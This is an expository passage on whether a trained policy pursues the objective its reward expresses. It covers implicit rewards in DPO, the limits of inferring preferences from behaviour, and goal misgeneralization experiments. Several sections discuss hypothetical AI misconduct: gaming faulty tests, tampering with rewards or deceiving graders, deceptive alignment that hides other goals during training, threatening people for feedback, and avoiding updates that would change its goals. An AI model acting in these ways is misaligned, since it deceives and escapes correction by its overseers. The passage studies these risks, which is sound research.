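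Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they can't simply be reused elsewhere. They suggest training an explicit reward model from the finished Q-function. Within one environment, the method works well. On a simulated hopping robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. On a simulated humanoid, the policy trained on a single demonstration scored 5,227. The expert scored 5,313, and GAIL, the imitation method that Fu and colleagues also used for comparison, scored 233.

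The policy alone contains less information than the Q-function. A probability of 0.73 for left fixes only the difference between the two Q-values at A. Values of 6 and 5 would produce the same behaviour, but the inferred reward for leaving A would then be 5. This is the same ambiguity that reward shaping creates. Garg and colleagues resolve it with a regularizer, an extra training term that favours some rewards over others, for example small ones over large ones. The designer therefore partly determines which reward is chosen among those that fit the behaviour equally well.

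In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) apply the inversion to human comparisons of short clips of behaviour. Earlier methods learned the reward and the policy separately and could use up to four networks. Hejna and Sadigh replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry model with $Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ and train the Q-function to fit the human choices. They prove that, for a fixed policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function. On robotics benchmarks, the method was competitive with others that used much larger reward models.

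The method also needs a regularizer. Adding the same number to every reward raises the Q-values but doesn't change the predicted choices between clips of equal length, so without a penalty the Q-values can keep growing and training may never converge. When there is only one step, the method reduces to DPO.

A language model's answer can also be treated as a series of steps, one per token. The implicit reward of the whole answer is then the sum of the log ratios for each token. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, a 2026 paper, describes how developers use these log ratios as scores to train policies. The policies then get feedback on each step of a solution when people have only marked whole answers right or wrong. An explicit reward model that gives one score per answer doesn't provide feedback on each step.

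According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the implicit reward in the many-step case is an optimal advantage, and the data determine it only up to shaping. A token can score highly because people like it or because it usually leads to a good ending, so the token scores are not simply a list of what people value.

### What a separate reward model adds

At the exact optimum, anyone with the policy, the reference policy and $\beta$ can calculate the reward for any answer, up to the harmless term that depends on the prompt. Storing the reward separately then adds no information. This supports the critics' claim that a separate reward model isn't what gives a system an objective. It also helps the defenders, because it shows that an objective can be well defined and computable even when it shares its weights with the skill. An inspector can score any text with the implicit reward, much as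 with a reward model.

Trained policies usually fall short of the optimum, though. The reward model gave the two answers about the sky scores of 2.0 and 0.5. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million. If training stops after multiplying it by 4, as in the example above, the implicit reward gap is 0.14, less than a tenth of the reward model's gap of 1.5. An inspector with only the two policies would conclude that people were nearly indifferent between the answers.

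The implicit reward can't reveal this shortfall by itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that any policy, however it was produced, is the exact optimum of its own implicit reward, as long as it never gives answers that have zero probability under the reference. If a programming error made the policy swear at users, its implicit reward would be high for swearing. Developers who had also kept an explicit reward model would have an independent record of what training was supposed to reinforce. They could compare it with the implicit reward and see that training had produced behaviour the reward model did not score highly.

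DPO trains no separate reward model, and it can go wrong even when training finds the lowest possible loss. In the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan points out that DPO is equivalent to training a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it only if the policy can adjust the probability of every answer to every prompt independently. A real language model has far fewer weights than possible texts, so changing the probability of one answer also changes others. Gopalan describes a case with one prompt, three answers and a single adjustable weight in which DPO can make the policy worse than it was before training.

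For example, suppose that answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, −5 and 0, and that each starts with a probability of one third. A weight $\theta$ multiplies the probability of A by $e^{\theta}$ and that of B by $e^{2\theta}$ before rescaling. Suppose also that $\beta = 1$ and that 98% of the comparisons are between A and C, with 1% for each of the other pairs. People usually prefer A to C, but the policy can make A more likely relative to C only by raising $\theta$, which increases the probability of B even more. The DPO loss is lowest at a $\theta$ of about 0.88, where the policy gives B, the worst answer, a probability of 0.63. With enough of these comparisons, a reward model that could score each answer independently would score B far below the other two, and reinforcement learning on that reward model would lower $\theta$.

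A separate reward model can also be the weaker part, if it can't represent what people want and the policy can. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that either DPO or the two-stage method, which trains a reward model first, can perform better, depending on how the reward model and the policy fall short. It also gives a constructed example where the reward depends on only a few features and the two-stage method needs far fewer comparisons than DPO.

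### Tests on answers the models had not seen

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward on the same comparisons and checked how often each ranked the better of two new answers first. They used three language models of 2 to 7 billion weights. When the new comparisons came from the collection used in training, the explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, about what chance would give. On other collections, it was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments. The implicit reward lost a modest amount of accuracy, about 3% on average and at most 7%.

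Lin and colleagues also used the explicit and implicit rewards separately to label new answers for further rounds of DPO. A first round raised the policy's win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit reward's.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They trained an explicit and an implicit reward with the same language model, comparisons and loss, changing only how the score was computed. In one experiment, the better answers agreed with a statement and the worse ones disagreed, with only four wordings of each. Both rewards learned to rank these perfectly. The researchers then reworded the answers without changing their meaning. The explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked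 only about 2% of them correctly.

Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit reward nearly reversed the correct ranking for the new wordings. Razin and colleagues trace this to how each reward changes during training. An explicit reward scores the internal state at the end of the answer, which tends to be similar for texts that mean the same thing. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising one lowers others. For example, making "Yes" more likely as the first word of an answer makes "Certainly" less likely, although both words express agreement.

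They then ran larger tests with six language models. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Training comparisons | Test comparisons | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat answers, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and programming | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New maths answers | 97.1% | 97.2% |
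| Maths | Maths answers from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and programming | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward generalises better to new wording, but after training on chat, the implicit reward was ten points more accurate on maths and programming. Razin and colleagues do not establish why. After training on maths, neither reward did much better than guessing on chat and programming.

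Explicit reward models also outscored an implicit one on *RMGAP* (2026), a later benchmark that tests whether reward models generalize across diverse preferences. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama model with 8 billion weights averaged 55.4, while four explicit reward models of about the same size averaged between 61.9 and 70.0. But these models had different developers and training data, so the result is weaker evidence about the type of reward than the controlled comparisons are.

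These tests measure how well each reward predicts people's preferences, not how well it describes the policy. The implicit reward describes the policy better. When it ranked the reworded answers backwards, its ranking correctly reflected that training had made the reworded disagreements more likely relative to the reworded agreements. An explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons would have predicted people's preferences better but would not have shown this change in the policy.

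### Judging an answer without being able to write it

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* argues that the implicit reward is weaker because a policy trained with DPO has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them, and writing is usually harder. If this explanation were right, an implicit reward could represent an objective only to the extent that the policy had the skill to achieve it.

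Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem that Leike and colleagues had used as an analogy, which is to find a round trip that visits every point of a network once. They trained an implicit and an explicit reward to tell valid trips from invalid ones. On new networks, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward 98.0%. But the policy behind the implicit reward never produced a valid trip when asked, even on the networks it was trained on.

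This is possible because the implicit reward measures relative changes in probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy can score every valid trip 0.14 above every invalid one by making valid trips about four times as likely. If the reference policy produced a valid trip once in a billion attempts, the new policy would produce one about four times in a billion. Razin and colleagues prove that, in general, a score margin of $\delta$ requires the probability of a correct answer to rise by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

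A single set of weights can contain a nearly perfect test for success while giving the model almost no ability to achieve it. This kind of separation between objective and competence doesn't require a separate reward model. DPO may still be harder to fit for other reasons, such as the large number of token probabilities it has to adjust.

### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

All of these methods infer a reward from behaviour by assuming how that behaviour was produced. DPO's formula assumes the policy is exactly optimal under the KL penalty, and IQ-Learn assumes the expert chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can conclude without such an assumption.

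Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$. The reward $R$ is what the person wants, and the planner $p$ is a function that turns any reward into a policy, reflecting the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the person's policy $\pi$ completely looks for a pair with $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can output $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

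Suppose a system always goes to the goal in the left-right example, even after the two actions swap. It could be a perfect maximizer of a reward $R$ that gives 1 at the goal and 0 at the dead end, or a perfect minimizer of $-R$. It could also have no preferences at all and a planner that simply contains this behaviour. The maximizer and the minimizer behave alike in every environment, so watching an expert in several environments, which resolved some of the earlier ambiguities, can't distinguish them.

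Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an observer can't rule out the minimizer by preferring the simplest explanation. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. It takes only two minus signs to turn $(p, R)$ into its mirror image, which has the opposite planner and the opposite reward, so the two pairs are about equally complex.

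The pairs of planner and reward that make no sense as explanations are among the simplest that fit the policy. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy. A program that already contains the policy needs only a few more lines to add a planner that ignores rewards, or a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. This argument assumes a programming language that can express such operations briefly, as ordinary languages can.

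Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than these, but they don't prove it. Their evidence is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each price reflects what the person wants and how much is bias, and behaviour alone isn't enough to determine that. Yet people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable desire or a mistake, and that an AI system would need some of these assumptions too.

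The theorem also applies to the behaviour of a trained policy, even when developers used an explicit reward model and still have it. Suppose the reward model favours sympathetic replies, but the trained policy writes replies with tidy lists and little sympathy. The policy might be pursuing sympathy badly or pursuing tidy lists well, and both descriptions fit everything it writes. The reward model shows what training was meant to reinforce, but not which of these objectives the policy has. The policy's implicit reward doesn't show this either, since it gives high scores to lists in both cases.

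The choice between the descriptions affects what developers should expect if they make the system more capable. The system would write kinder replies if it were pursuing sympathy, and better lists if it were pursuing lists.

Developers have evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks. They know the training algorithm and the data, they can save copies of the policy as it changes, and they can examine its weights. If they found that the policy represents the user's distress, predicts which reply would relieve it, and makes an error in producing that reply, they would have a reason to prefer the first description. They would still be assuming that pursuing something consists of those internal steps. But this assumption is much more specific than any the theorem's observer can make, and they could test it by changing the steps and watching what the policy does.

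## How reward changes a policy during training

Understanding how a reward can affect a policy's weights during training helps in assessing claim (c), that the policy pursues the objective the reward model expresses.

### A single update

The simplest policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, repeats a short cycle. The policy writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the reward model scores it. The algorithm subtracts a baseline $b$, such as the average score of several answers to the same prompt, and changes the policy's weights $\theta$:

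$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \big(r(x,y) - b\big) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient at the end is the direction to move the weights to make this answer more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the baseline is 1.5. The Rayleigh answer about the sky scores 2.0, so its gradient is multiplied by +0.5 and the answer becomes more likely. The vague answer scores 0.5, so its gradient is multiplied by −1.0 and the answer becomes less likely. PPO works on the same principle but limits how far one update can change the probabilities.

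The reward model contributes only a number to the policy update. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) writes the training loss with the reward inside a "stop-gradient", which makes the software treat the reward as a constant. The update therefore contains no information about why the answer scored well.

Developers also usually apply the score at the end of the answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, while they spread the KL penalty across the tokens. REINFORCE then makes every word of a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that didn't affect the score. Over many samples, such words appear in both good and bad answers, so the changes roughly cancel. But if a feature appears in every good answer and no bad one, REINFORCE strengthens it even if it isn't the reason for the score.

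The policy's current weights also affect what an update strengthens. If two policies produce the same answer through different internal steps, the same reward will reinforce different steps in each.

The policy doesn't normally receive the score as input, because the reward function evaluates a response only after the policy has produced it, as *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) describes. The reward model isn't used after training, so a chatbot that answers users neither receives a reward nor computes one.

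### Two habits with the same reward

In a hypothetical, simplified version of an experiment with the video game CoinRun, a coin lies at the right-hand end of every training level, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. At the start of training, the policy seeks the coin in 20% of attempts, runs to the right-hand end whatever is there in 60%, and fails in the other 20%. If each habit is treated as a single action and the KL penalty's $\beta$ is 0.25, the formula for the best policy multiplies the probability of each successful habit by $e^{1/0.25}$, or about 54.6, before rescaling.

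| Habit | Before training | Reward | Best policy under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek the coin | 20% | 1 | 24.9% |
| Run to the right-hand end | 60% | 1 | 74.7% |
| Fail | 20% | 0 | 0.5% |

Training raises the average reward from 0.8 to more than 0.99, an almost perfect result by the usual measure, but running right remains three times as common as seeking the coin. The reward made the policy succeed more often without changing what it mostly pursues when it succeeds, which came from the starting model.

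This follows from a general formula. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the ratio between any two outputs under the best policy:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and only the reference policy matters. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the reference policy as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence. Equal rewards are then like evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well, which leaves the odds between them unchanged.

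More training of the same kind doesn't change the ratio. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) considers repeated rounds of training, each using the previous round's result as its reference policy. A second round in the coin game would reduce failures to less than 0.01%, but the ratio would still be 1 to 3.

Removing the KL penalty doesn't help either. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that when a reward only marks outputs correct or incorrect, plain REINFORCE does not distinguish among policies that are always correct. A policy that only seeks the coin, one that only runs to the right, and any mixture of the two all earn an average reward of 1.

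Which of these policies training approaches depends on where it starts. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the ratio between two outcomes changes during idealized training, when an algorithm takes very small steps and adjusts one number for each outcome:

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

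Here $p_i$ is the current probability of outcome $i$, and $a_i$ is its reward minus the policy's average reward. In the coin game, both successful habits start with $a = 0.2$. Running right gets a push of $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$, and seeking the coin gets $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. Training reinforces running right three times as much because the policy tries it three times as often. In the equation's solution, by the time failures have fallen to 0.5%, running right has risen from 60% to about 93% and seeking the coin has fallen from 20% to about 6%, even though seeking the coin never earned less reward.

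Sinha and colleagues write that this drift occurs even with a KL penalty. That can be true only of the part of the update that comes from the reward, since the best policy under the penalty keeps the ratio at 1 to 3. But the penalty compares the probabilities of outputs, so it preserves the ratio only if the two habits produce different outputs in training. If both produce the same button presses in every training level, a shift from one to the other doesn't change the penalty, and the same idealized training ends at about 93% and 6% with or without it.

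Sinha and colleagues propose correcting the drift by dividing the reward for each outcome by how often the policy produces it. This would keep distinct outcomes in balance, but it wouldn't separate the two habits, because they have the same outcome in training.

Real networks have no separate parameter for each habit, and PPO only approximates the best policy, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Dymetman argues that when a network can't represent the ideal mixture of right answers, lowering $\beta$ tends to concentrate the network on a few of those answers. The final proportions in a real policy are therefore hard to predict. The example shows only that a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while what it pursues depends on something other than the reward.

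*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that reinforcement learning can shift a model's sampled behaviour towards higher reward while leaving much of its earlier knowledge intact. Tendencies from pretraining could also survive when no reward opposes them.

### The claim that reward is not the optimization target

An influential argument from 2022 supports a more general conclusion, based on how updates work. It applies to algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy without planning ahead, and it consists of three claims.

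Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a reward. This phrase describes what the algorithm does to the policy, so it doesn't imply that the trained policy must be trying to maximize reward, as many people conclude. The policy might have learned anything that happened to earn reward, including a fixed habit.

According to the same argument, a reward function in practice determines which of the policy's internal steps training strengthens, and does not work as a statement of how good outcomes are. Reward shaping fits this description well, because a designer can reward a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal without thinking that the movement is valuable in itself.

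The boldest claim is that trained policies will not mainly pursue the reward signal itself. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts litter in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot has just recognized litter, reached for it and dropped it in the bin, so the update strengthens those steps. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward, but it still has no motive to press the button, because training has not strengthened any steps that aim at the reward. It may even have a reason not to press the button, since the resulting reward could train it to press buttons and ignore litter.

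Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but they typically require the system to keep trying every action in every situation. No real-world system can do this; a robot that tried every action, for example, would soon destroy itself.

According to this argument, developers should ask which rewards would build good motives in the policy, instead of looking for a reward that would be safe to maximize. If that is right, the reward model is still a useful training tool, but it does not store the system's objective.

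### An objective inside the policy

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish the objective of training from any objective the trained system has in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They use the term "base objective" for the criterion that training uses to select among possible systems, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected total reward.

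"Risks from Learned Optimization" counts a trained system as an optimizer only if it searches internally, for example through possible plans, for options that score highly on an objective represented inside it. The paper calls such a system a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective. A bottle cap serves a purpose by keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search and the objective was its designer's. A policy that consists of habits could likewise have no mesa-objective.

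Hubinger and colleagues write that once training is over, the system's output no longer depends on the base objective but on its mesa-objective, if it has one. They therefore divide the safety problem into outer alignment, which means getting the base objective to match what the designers want, and inner alignment, which means getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. Leike and colleagues' reward-result gap is the difference between the reward model and the reward that a policy's behaviour seems to maximize. A policy whose mesa-objective differs from the base objective could produce this gap.

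In one of the paper's examples, a system learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. There, a policy that pursues doors earns the same reward as one that pursues red things. If someone later paints the doors blue and puts other red objects in the mazes, the policy that pursues red things will navigate just as skilfully, but to the wrong objects.

Another example shows that better data may not be enough to determine what a policy pursues. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends only on the lamp. The reward arrives when the lamp lights, not when the button is pressed, so its timing is evidence that the lamp matters. But training selects policies by their outputs. A policy that pursues button presses and a policy that pursues light will both press the button as often as they can, so training doesn't favour either.

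Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a system may do better by pursuing a substitute objective, or proxy, than by pursuing the base objective it is trained on. Pursuing the base objective directly means working out at every step what will lead to it, and a good proxy lets the system skip that work. They compare this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people care about things such as food and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to reason that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. The rewards discussed earlier, which specify intermediate steps as well as a final goal, provide the same kind of shortcut, but here the intermediate steps become part of what the policy pursues.

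Hubinger and colleagues expect that some proxy objective will usually be simpler to represent than a correct one, because there are many more proxies. This is a reason to expect a problem, but they do not estimate how often it occurs, and they say that no complete theory of it exists. They also assume that internal search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this is unclear.

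### Whether training selects for seeking reward

Critics of the 2022 argument reply that training still favours whatever earns more reward. A policy that understands its situation and does whatever it expects to score well should beat one that tries to complete the task, at least wherever the two behave differently. They will behave differently during training because real rewards contain errors.

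The argument's defenders answer that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot gets a reward exactly when litter lands in the bin, training favours a policy that aims to get litter into the bin as much as one that aims at reward. They add that evolution selected for spreading genes but produced people who mostly pursue other things. This answer works when reward and the outcome always occur together, but it doesn't address the critics' point about errors.

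The formula for the best policy shows that the disagreement depends on how far training moves the policy from its starting point. Suppose a policy tries to do the task in 99% of attempts and seeks a high score in the other 1%. In nine tasks out of ten, both habits earn a reward of 1. In the tenth, the reward model mistakenly gives 0 for doing the task and 1 for seeking a high score. The average rewards are then 0.9 and 1, respectively. With $\beta = 0.25$, the odds of seeking a high score rise by a factor of $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, so the habit goes from 1% of attempts to about 1.5%. With $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the habit appears in more than 99% of attempts. Twenty-five rounds at $\beta = 0.25$, each starting from the result of the last, would have the same effect.

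The critics are right when training on a flawed reward is strong enough, but the defenders have a point when training is weak and the starting model rarely seeks reward. The calculation assumes that the policy must learn one habit for all tasks. If the reward model's mistakes follow a pattern, the policy could learn to exploit them where they occur and do the task honestly everywhere else.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes the risk of strong training for a hypothetical future system that learns somewhat like a brain. Training makes the system's motives match future reward more and more closely, until they fit the reward's errors too. If human feedback is part of the reward, for example, the system might threaten people to get good feedback. Developers could limit this by stopping training early, but that also preserves more of the habits the policy started with.

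Selection pressure can also favour the behaviour the designers want. If the coin lies somewhere else in one training level out of ten, running right earns 0.9 on average. With $\beta = 0.25$, coin-seeking rises from 20% to about 33%, which is better than 25% but still a minority. With $\beta = 0.05$, it rises to about 71%.

However, selection can act only on behaviour that the policy tries. Suppose a lever at the left-hand end of each level gives a reward of 100. A policy that always runs right never pulls the lever, so no update favours pulling it. Defenders of the 2022 argument suggest that a capable policy might deliberately avoid such a lever because it foresees how the resulting update would change what it pursues, much as some people refuse a first dose of an addictive drug because they foresee how it would change them.

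Critics argue that a system that can predict an update should also be able to predict the reward that causes it, and they expect such a system to pursue that reward. This expectation is reasonable for a system that plans by predicted reward. For other systems, the critics are assuming the point in dispute, since a policy that doesn't pursue reward has no reason to take an action just because it can predict that the action will be rewarded.

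### Policies that learn to seek reward

An algorithm that does no planning can still produce a policy that seeks reward by an internal procedure. In the earlier choice between left and right, left earns 1 and right earns 0, but now someone occasionally swaps the rewards without warning. A simple network with no memory, however, just learns to go left. After a swap, it keeps going left until further training changes its weights, because it has learned an action and nothing in it responds to the reward.

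If the network has a memory and its input includes the rewards from its recent choices, training can produce a network that goes left until it has received several zeros in a row and then switches to right. Its weights don't change when it switches. REINFORCE has only strengthened what worked, which here was a procedure for tracking the reward and following it. Policy-gradient training can therefore produce a reward-seeking policy.

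This works only if the policy's input contains some sign of the reward. A chatbot doesn't normally receive its score, but a programming assistant that runs tests and reads the results receives something close to one. Its input also includes the earlier steps of its work, which serve as a memory. It could learn to try one approach after another until the tests pass, and it would still follow that procedure after training.

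Planning systems are a clearer exception. A system that searches for the action with the highest predicted reward uses a reward, or an estimate of one, every time it acts.

Pretraining raises another difficulty for the argument. The litter robot had no concept of reward when its habits formed, so there was no reasoning about reward for training to strengthen. A language model is pretrained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Suppose it writes in its reasoning that graders tend to prefer answers with headings, then adds headings and gets a high score. The update strengthens both the reasoning about graders and the habit of adding headings. If this happens across mathematics, poetry and programming, the reasoning about graders could become more general than any habit useful in only one subject.

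The researcher who made the 2022 argument has since conceded this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than before, for two further reasons. Language models have read many stories in which clever AI systems pursue reward, and may come to imitate them. Developers could also probably make a language model put reward first by telling it to. The researcher still maintains that nobody should assume a trained policy pursues reward by definition, that realistic reward functions don't represent goals, and that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a system into a reward optimizer unprompted.

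A reward optimizer, in this sense, is a policy that reliably chooses reward when it must choose between getting reward and completing the task. The researcher has proposed a test that could prove the prediction wrong. The policy must choose reward in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks. This tendency must come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that encourage it. The policy must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the scores.

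The last condition excludes specification gaming, such as writing a program that only returns the expected answers to the tests. Some critics consider this behaviour proof that language models do optimize reward, so the dispute is partly about definitions. A policy that games tests may aim to pass them without aiming to increase the number that training computes from them, in which case it doesn't qualify as a reward optimizer. The distinction matters less for claim (c), because whether the policy aims at the tests or at the number, it isn't pursuing what its designers meant to reward.

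A model's statement that it wants a high reward doesn't settle whether reward is its ultimate aim. The model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a phrase from pretraining. It might also want reward as a means to something else.

### Three policies with the same score

Suppose developers want a policy that writes working programs, and they give it a reward of 1 whenever its program passes a set of tests. During training the policy can't see the tests, and a program passes if and only if it works. At least three kinds of policy could earn a perfect score.

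- One policy pursues programs that work, which is what the developers meant the reward to express. It has internalized the intended objective. If a later test contains an error, it writes the correct program anyway and fails the test.
- Another pursues what the reward actually scores, which is passing tests. If it can read the faulty test, it writes a program that gives the wrong answer the test expects. A reward optimizer is a more extreme relative of this policy, since it would change the recorded score if it could.
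- A third pursues something that merely coincided with success in training. Perhaps all the training problems had textbook solutions, and it learned to write programs that look like those in textbooks. On a problem that needs an unusual solution, it competently writes a textbook program that doesn't work. This is goal misgeneralization.

The reward is the same in all three cases, so an inspector would learn the same things from it each time. Someone who found the error by reading the tests closely could predict what the test-passing policy would do, but the same prediction would be wrong for the other two. A real policy may also combine these tendencies or switch between them depending on the prompt, and then no single objective describes it.

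Hubinger and colleagues describe another possibility that would be harder to detect, which they call deceptive alignment. A policy with some other objective might understand the reward well enough to pursue it as a means, for example to stop training from changing that objective. It would choose high-scoring programs during training, much as the test-passing policy does, but would have no reason to continue once it concluded that training was over.

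## What goals trained policies acquire

A policy could get a perfect training score with any of several goals. To find out which one it has learned, researchers change the situation so that these goals would lead to different behaviour, and watch what the policy does. In many of these experiments the reward is correct throughout, so a faulty reward can't explain why a policy later pursues the wrong goal.

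### The coin and the wall

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the real version of the coin experiment in the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Reaching the coin ended the level and earned a reward of 10, the only reward available. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in a random reachable place.

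The policy still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its competence carried over to the new levels without the intended objective. The reward function rewarded only getting the coin, so someone who read it would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

A character running right will often hit the coin by accident, so success rates in this test can overstate how much a policy pursues coins. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, trained a policy on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference may come entirely from the trained policy's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

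Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy gets low reward in a new environment but still acts capably and appears to optimize a different reward. To make this precise, they compare how likely it is that a recorded path came from a policy trying to reach some goal or from an arbitrary policy without one. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was more than 0.999 for a policy that reliably went to the goal's old position, and about 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random everywhere else.

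This calculation avoids the limit in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem only by assuming how a system with a goal would behave. It also becomes intractable in larger environments, so in CoinRun the researchers had to infer the goal from further tests.

One of those tests suggests that another part of the same system may not be a reliable guide to a policy's goal. PPO trains a critic alongside the policy to estimate the value of each state, and uses those estimates to update the policy. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

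The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall, so a policy with the same goal should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the policy reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The reward was for reaching the coin, but the critic had learned to value being near the wall, and the policy had learned to move right.

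Policies learned different substitute goals in other games. In one maze, the policy was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Neither choice is wrong according to the training reward, because it did not specify whether colour or shape mattered.

In a game with keys and chests, the policy earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had the reverse. In test levels, the policy went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which were the ones it already had. Marklund and colleagues worry about rewards that contain means as well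 as ends. Here the reward covered only the end, opening chests, but the policy still acquired the means, collecting keys, as a goal.

### How much variety training needs

Langosco and colleagues also trained policies with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result, then trained a policy with the coin's positions spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. That policy pursued coins anywhere in a level, including places where it had never seen one.

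This is the best evidence in favour of claim (c). The reward stayed the same in every run, and a modest change to the levels was enough for the policy to internalize it. But the amount of variety needed differs a lot between tasks. In a maze task, Langosco and colleagues placed the goal, a piece of cheese, at random within a region in the upper right corner. The policy kept navigating by location until the region was quite large.

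In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a few informative levels may not be enough to stop a policy from learning a substitute goal. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that pursues the substitute goal perfectly gets less than the best possible reward there. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing, the total reward in a level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training ends within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward. They prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can end with a policy that pursues the substitute goal in every level.

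For example, suppose the coin lies somewhere other than the end in 1 level out of 100. A policy that always runs right loses at most 0.01 in average reward compared with one that seeks the coin. If training stops within 0.01 of the optimum, either policy is an acceptable result. The reward therefore can't rule out the policy that always runs right, though the theorem doesn't establish which of the two training will find.

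In the experiments, a simulated mouse moved through small mazes. In one game, cheese usually lay in the top left corner. In another, it usually lay on a dish, and a third game had keys and chests. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels misgeneralized in the corner and chest games until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, while about 1% was enough in the dish game. Together with the 2% in CoinRun, these figures suggest that nobody can know in advance what share is safe.

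Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the reward it misses there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

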